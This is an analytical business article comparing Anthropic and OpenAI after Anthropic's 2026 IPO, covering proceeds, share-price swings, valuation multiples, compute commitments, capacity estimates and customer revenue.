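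*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of the year, and that about $3.45 billion remained after it spent $482 million on equipment. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter alone. Anthropic's surplus may not last, because the company used to rent nearly everything but has begun to buy chips for some data centers that other companies operate.

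At the end of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08. OpenAI still had more revenue in the first quarter, with about $5.7 billion against Anthropic's $4.7 billion, but Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew 144% and OpenAI's grew 18%.

OpenAI's growth sped up in the third quarter while Anthropic's slowed, so the two companies are now growing at almost the same rate. OpenAI is no longer falling further behind in percentage terms, but at third-quarter rates it would need more than six years to catch up.

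### What Anthropic's IPO raised

Reports of the proceeds from Anthropic's share sale range from $81 billion to more than $100 billion because they count different blocks of shares. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, including about 24 million that belonged to its co-founders. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million. When the sale closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that seven technology companies had also bought 313 million non-voting shares privately at the same price.

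| Shares counted | Total sold | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| Original offering | $81.3 billion | $79.4 billion |
| Plus the banks' option | $93.5 billion | $91.6 billion |
| Plus the private sale | $119.5 billion | $117.6 billion |

These sums are before fees. Anthropic already had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Tully's reading of the S-1, so it should now have around $240 billion. OpenAI had about $111 billion, counting its September balance and the November money, before fourth-quarter losses.

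The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All of them sell chips or computing capacity to the AI industry, so critics of OpenAI's circular financing could make the same complaint about Anthropic. The complaint would be weaker, though, because the seven supplied 22% of the money, whereas Amazon and Nvidia promised 66% of OpenAI's March round. The $26 billion from Anthropic's seven buyers is more than OpenAI is now trying to raise in total, and OpenAI relies on four of them for its own chips or cloud capacity.

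Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.49 trillion. Investors had expected $2 trillion over the summer, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, but the company had marketed the shares at $70 to $78, which implied only $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Anthropic achieved the higher price, and drew orders for almost seven times the number of shares on offer, even though the Nasdaq 100 index was down 13% from its October peak.

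Trading has been erratic since. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and rose as high as $114.99 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed that day at just over $97, while major US indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The next week they fell to $73.85, 11% below the IPO price, before recovering to $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December they closed at a record. The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could lift the shares further, since funds that track the index will have to buy them.

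News outlets report different market values for Anthropic because they use two different share counts. During trading on 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave a value of $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The same day, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave nearly $2.2 trillion at $122.14, which implies about 18 billion. The smaller count probably covers only existing shares. The larger, "fully diluted" count adds shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) reports $1.3 trillion for 19 November, which fits the smaller count.

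Private companies normally quote fully diluted valuations, so OpenAI's $1.25 trillion should be compared with Anthropic's larger figures. The table divides those figures by four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

| Date | Share price | Fully diluted value | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO price | $83 | $1.49 trillion | 22 |
| 19 November, close | $97 | $1.74 trillion | 26 |
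| Following week, low | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | 20 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.91 trillion | 28 |
| 3 December, during trading | $122.14 | $2.19 trillion | 32 |

By the same measure, the autumn round values OpenAI at 31 times revenue. In late November, an investor could buy Anthropic's shares at about two-thirds of that multiple and resell them the same day. About a week later, the two companies had about the same multiple, and Anthropic's valuation had passed the $2 trillion that investors had hoped for in the summer.

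### Obligations and how firm they are

AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion of signed compute contracts for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI has less revenue to pay for them. Its contracts are 18 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with 10 times for Anthropic.

Published totals for Anthropic vary, as they do for OpenAI. Tully found $630 billion across seven agreements in the S-1 of 26 October. An amended filing of 10 November gives a broader total of $900.9 billion, which includes commitments signed after September and an estimated $451.2 billion of payments on leases that had not yet begun. Anthropic could end some of those leases, and others depend on the landlord finding finance or getting permits. AIStockWire's count is the most useful for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI because it applies one method to both companies.

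The tracker classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable contracts include minimum-spending agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can leave any of these agreements if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft agreement that Microsoft fails to deliver.

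Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI hasn't published its terms, so its contracts may be just as firm as Anthropic's and leave it no more freedom.

Firm contracts do help the buyer, because a supplier with a guaranteed customer can borrow more easily and is less likely to give the capacity to someone else. Anthropic, by contrast, pays $1.25 billion a month for access to SpaceX's supercomputers through May 2029, but either company can cancel with ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic can therefore never be sure of more than three months of that capacity, and SpaceX also develops competing models.

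The disadvantage is that Anthropic's customers have made no similar promise. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). As of June, customers had committed by contract to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices for signing non-cancelable contracts that last several years.

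Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, a yearly rate of $22.4 billion, so its bill is about to more than triple. The table compares the $70.7 billion with revenue over the same twelve months.

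| Revenue change each quarter | Revenue over twelve months | Revenue minus the $70.7 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% decline | $52 billion | -$18 billion |
| No change | $68 billion | -$3 billion |
| 10% growth | $87 billion | $16 billion |
| 20% growth | $109 billion | $39 billion |

Anthropic would also have to pay its staff and all its other costs from what was left. Even so, it could easily cover the $18 billion in the first row, which is less than a tenth of its cash. The later years are more demanding, because Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its obligations to fall due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. It can pay that only if its revenue keeps growing well past its present level.

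Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows what customers will buy. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a pessimistic forecast that revenue should beat about nine times in ten. Anthropic has since signed up for much more capacity, including more than $100 billion with Amazon in April and contracts worth $245 billion that it signed or amended after June, so his statement is only a rough guide to how cautious the company is now.

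Anthropic's firm contracts look like a strength for now. The company is growing quickly and has enough cash to cover a bad year or two, and short-term capacity costs at least twice as much as capacity under the five-year contracts on file. In a long slump, the contracts would hurt Anthropic badly. OpenAI would be in at least as much trouble, because it already loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue and would enter the slump with less than half as much cash as Anthropic.

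### Computing capacity

Comparable figures for each company's running capacity are hard to find, but their spending allows a crude estimate. At the five-year rates of $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year per megawatt, Anthropic's second-quarter compute spending would have paid for 1.2 to 2.3 gigawatts. OpenAI's third-quarter compute costs are not public, but if compute made up half of its $20.9 billion of costs, the same method gives 2.2 to 4.3 gigawatts.

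OpenAI therefore probably had more capacity in the middle of 2026, though the assumption of half is a guess and the quarters differ. Anthropic has been catching up. Its SpaceX contract costs $15 billion a year, which would pay for 0.8 to 1.5 gigawatts at five-year rates. Because either side can easily cancel the contract, SpaceX may charge more than those rates, which would leave Anthropic with less capacity.

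OpenAI and Anthropic have announced computing plans of about the same size. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic listed agreements with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts and with Google and Broadcom for another 5, in a statement published by its investor GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI announced in April that it had contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States.

The 5-gigawatt Amazon figure deserves some skepticism. Anthropic agreed in April to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and this seems to be the contract behind the figure. If Anthropic bought 5 gigawatts for the whole decade, it would pay about $2 million per megawatt per year. OpenAI's $100 billion Amazon contract, which includes about 2 gigawatts over eight years, works out to roughly $6 million per megawatt per year. Either most of Anthropic's capacity arrives late in the decade, or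 Anthropic has committed to much less than 5 gigawatts and has the right to ask for more.

Anthropic also depends on other companies' credit, as OpenAI does in Ohio. A separate company owes the $35 billion of chip-backed debt that Anthropic arranged in June. That company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt, which makes the deal weaker evidence that lenders will trust an AI developer to repay them. Broadcom had to provide a guarantee for Anthropic, as Nvidia did for OpenAI's landlord, although Broadcom's was much smaller.

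Construction delays could create a bigger difference between the two companies than the totals in their signed contracts do. Anthropic's capacity is spread across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller suppliers, one of which is due to deliver about 401 megawatts in Kentucky during 2027 and 2028. OpenAI has also spread its orders, but Oracle accounts for 41% of its contracts by value, and Oracle's next large campus for OpenAI got its gas permit only in November.

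### Customers and products

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, especially for programming and for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Tully counts 11,900 Anthropic customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. If usage-based business sales were still 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, they came to about $13.6 billion, more than OpenAI's total revenue.

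OpenAI's business sales are smaller than Anthropic's, but Greg Brockman says they now make up most of OpenAI's revenue, which would mean at least $5 billion in the third quarter. Landymore finds it almost ironic that OpenAI favored a general, consumer-focused approach and still earns most of its money from businesses.

According to Bloomberg reporting that Dina cites, OpenAI's recovery came from new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents. The price cuts in particular should worry Anthropic. In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors that it might have to lower its own prices, and its compute bill would stay the same if it did. Price cuts are risky for OpenAI too, but its loss per dollar of revenue fell in the quarter, so the extra sales seem to have more than offset the lower prices.

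OpenAI's consumer business is the one large asset that Anthropic lacks. ChatGPT has most of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 90% pay nothing. Serving them is expensive, but OpenAI could earn income from them through advertising or shopping. An extra dollar a month from each of the 1.1 billion who don't pay would bring in about $13 billion a year, more than OpenAI raised in November. OpenAI hasn't yet shown that it can earn that much from them. Consumers provided less than $5 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or about $4 per weekly user.

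Anthropic's revenue is larger than OpenAI's but probably less stable. A few thousand companies could all cut their AI budgets in a recession, whereas the millions of individual subscribers to a consumer business like OpenAI's are unlikely to leave in the same month.

### Is OpenAI the "biggest loser"?

Landymore quotes an investor in both companies who told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." In the published quotation, the investor didn't explain what OpenAI had lost.

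If the investor meant the missing money, the timing doesn't fit well, because OpenAI lowered its price on 22 October and its target on 30 October, almost three weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. The IPO may still have hurt OpenAI's round in advance, because some funds could have been saving cash for it. Anthropic also published its S-1 on 26 October, in the week of OpenAI's deadline, which gave investors detailed accounts to compare with OpenAI's private figures.

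Anthropic did not use up all the money available for AI shares. Investors ordered almost seven times the 825 million shares on offer. At $70 or more a share, those orders were worth around $400 billion. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so the true demand was smaller. But many must have received fewer shares than they wanted, and by 1 December OpenAI had sold them little or none of the remaining $9 billion of its round.

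Given this, Sam Altman's claim that demand for AI shares far outstrips supply is rather puzzling. Stan reports that he made it in the week of the IPO. He was clearly right about Anthropic's shares, but the supply of OpenAI's shares exceeded demand at a $1.25 trillion valuation. The likely reasons are the price, the losses and the difficulty of selling private shares, all of which Anthropic's IPO made more obvious by giving investors a better comparison.

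The comparison with Anthropic hurt OpenAI most in the last week of November, when Anthropic's shares were at their lowest. By 3 December it had become much more favorable to OpenAI. Friar can now tell undecided investors that stock market investors pay as much for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue as OpenAI is asking for each dollar of its own. They may answer that Anthropic nearly breaks even and OpenAI doesn't, which is a good reason to pay more for Anthropic. Her case would also weaken if Anthropic's shares fell again, and they have already fallen more than a third from their peak once.

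The more lasting harm may be to OpenAI's position with suppliers. With $240 billion in cash, Anthropic can offer to pay in advance for chips or a finished data center, and a developer choosing between the two companies as tenants will find it easier to borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. OpenAI still has over $90 billion, so suppliers will continue to deal with it, but it may have to offer a higher price or find a guarantor where Anthropic doesn't.

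OpenAI also benefited from Anthropic's IPO. Oreskovic notes that Anthropic was the first company devoted to developing leading AI models to go public. It raised more than $90 billion in the offering alone, in a falling market, so OpenAI's plan to raise $60 billion or more in 2027 looks more realistic than it did in the summer. Investors who want to own both companies will also need to buy OpenAI shares.

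The Financial Times, as quoted by The News International, wrote that it was too soon to say OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, because OpenAI and Anthropic had "only recently traded places". Anthropic overtook OpenAI in a single quarter, growing at a rate that neither company has come close to since.
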